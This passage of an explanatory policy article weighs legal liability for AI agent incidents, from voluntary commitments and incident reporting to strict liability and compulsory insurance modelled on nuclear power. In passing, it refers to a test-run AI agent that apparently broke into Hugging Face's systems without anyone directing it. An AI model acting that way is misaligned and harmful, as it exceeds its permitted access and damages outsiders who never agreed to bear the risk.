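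Bessent can oppose an exemption without supporting new liability, so his position is consistent with President Trump's opposition to more regulation. On 29 September the White House announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to controls and audits, under which "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Trump called it "morally binding". According to Krishnan, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that a company could simply choose to stop being morally bound. Voluntary commitments can be useful because companies can agree to them quickly and change them as the technology changes. They are less useful to an outsider like Hugging Face, which needs a right to compensation whether or not the developer still feels committed.

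Critics of the bill worry about competition with China. At the hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind, and Senator Rick Scott made a similar argument. RedState warns that heavy penalties would discourage development, and compares the proposal to making a car manufacturer pay when a robber escapes in one of its cars.

That comparison works for a criminal who deliberately uses an agent to hack. If the developer had reasonable safeguards, it is hard to see why it should be liable for the crime. In the Hugging Face breach, however, nobody deliberately used the agent to hack, so a better comparison would be a manufacturer whose car drove itself to the bank and broke in.

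The concern about chilling is stronger for safety tests. If every test creates evidence that the company "knew" of a danger, its lawyers may advise it to test less. A "had reason to know" standard reduces the temptation to stay deliberately ignorant but does not remove it. A developer that expects to pay for accidents after release also has a reason to test thoroughly beforehand, though a weaker one if it thinks nobody will trace the accident to its agent.

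Liability could also discourage companies from admitting what went wrong. At the hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, called for companies to share more about incidents, and several senators agreed. Legislators could require companies to report incidents and set the penalty for not reporting higher than what a company could hope to save by staying silent. They could also limit how plaintiffs can use the reports. Under American law, plaintiffs claiming damages for an air crash cannot use the official investigators' conclusions about the cause, but they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would let companies write frankly about their mistakes while keeping the logs available to victims.

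### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Suppose a careful developer's test runs harm an outsider once in every 10,000 runs, and the harm averages $2 million. Each run then costs outsiders $200 on average. Under a negligence rule, the careful developer pays none of that, so it will go ahead with a run that is worth only $150 to it. Under strict liability, it would pay the $200, so it would cancel that run but still go ahead with one worth $1,000. It would also have a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require.

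The drawback is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their work. If a safety test is worth $150 to the developer and $500 to the public, it is worth running despite the $200 risk, but a developer that has to pay the $200 may cancel it. A subsidy could solve this for some tests, though somebody would have to decide which to subsidise.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence liability can still lead companies to improve their tests and controls, as it has in computer security. Ohm wants Congress to impose strict liability on developers and deployers. LaCasse reports that he would limit it to serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyberattacks. Ohm would also let consumers sue for damages and losses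 when an agent commits a cyberattack. His strict liability rule would not cover the Hugging Face incident, because nobody was hurt.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil makes a more ambitious proposal, to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which courts already impose strict liability. He would also require insurance, because without it a small company could take an enormous risk, go bankrupt and leave the victims unpaid.

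Insurance can't cover every possible disaster, so Weil would charge developers extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose that one such accident in 1,000 would be a catastrophe costing $100 billion, and the developer and its insurer could pay only $20 billion. The missing $80 billion, divided by 1,000, is $80 million. A developer that caused $10 million of damage in a smaller accident would pay that plus the $80 million, for a total of $90 million. This would give it a financial reason to prevent a catastrophe it couldn't pay for in full.

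The calculation is easy, but nobody knows whether the right figure is one in 1,000 or one in a million, and hindsight could raise a jury's estimate. Surprise would still matter a little, because strict liability for dangerous activities usually covers only the kind of harm that makes them dangerous. A tiger's owner, for example, is strictly liable if it bites someone, but not necessarily if someone trips over it while it is asleep. A developer could still argue that its agent caused a kind of harm that nobody associates with AI.

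One model for the insurance is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear power. It requires each nuclear plant to carry private insurance, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. In a serious accident, operators must also give up many of their legal defences, so victims do not need to prove carelessness.

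A shared fund gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all been liable for one another's accidents, one of them might have checked Irregular's test environment much earlier. Insurers could also inspect companies and charge careless ones more. But insurers know far more about reactors than about AI agents, and a flaw in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

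The nuclear scheme also caps the industry's liability, which AI companies would like but Bessent presumably would not. If the fund runs out, Congress has to decide who pays the rest.
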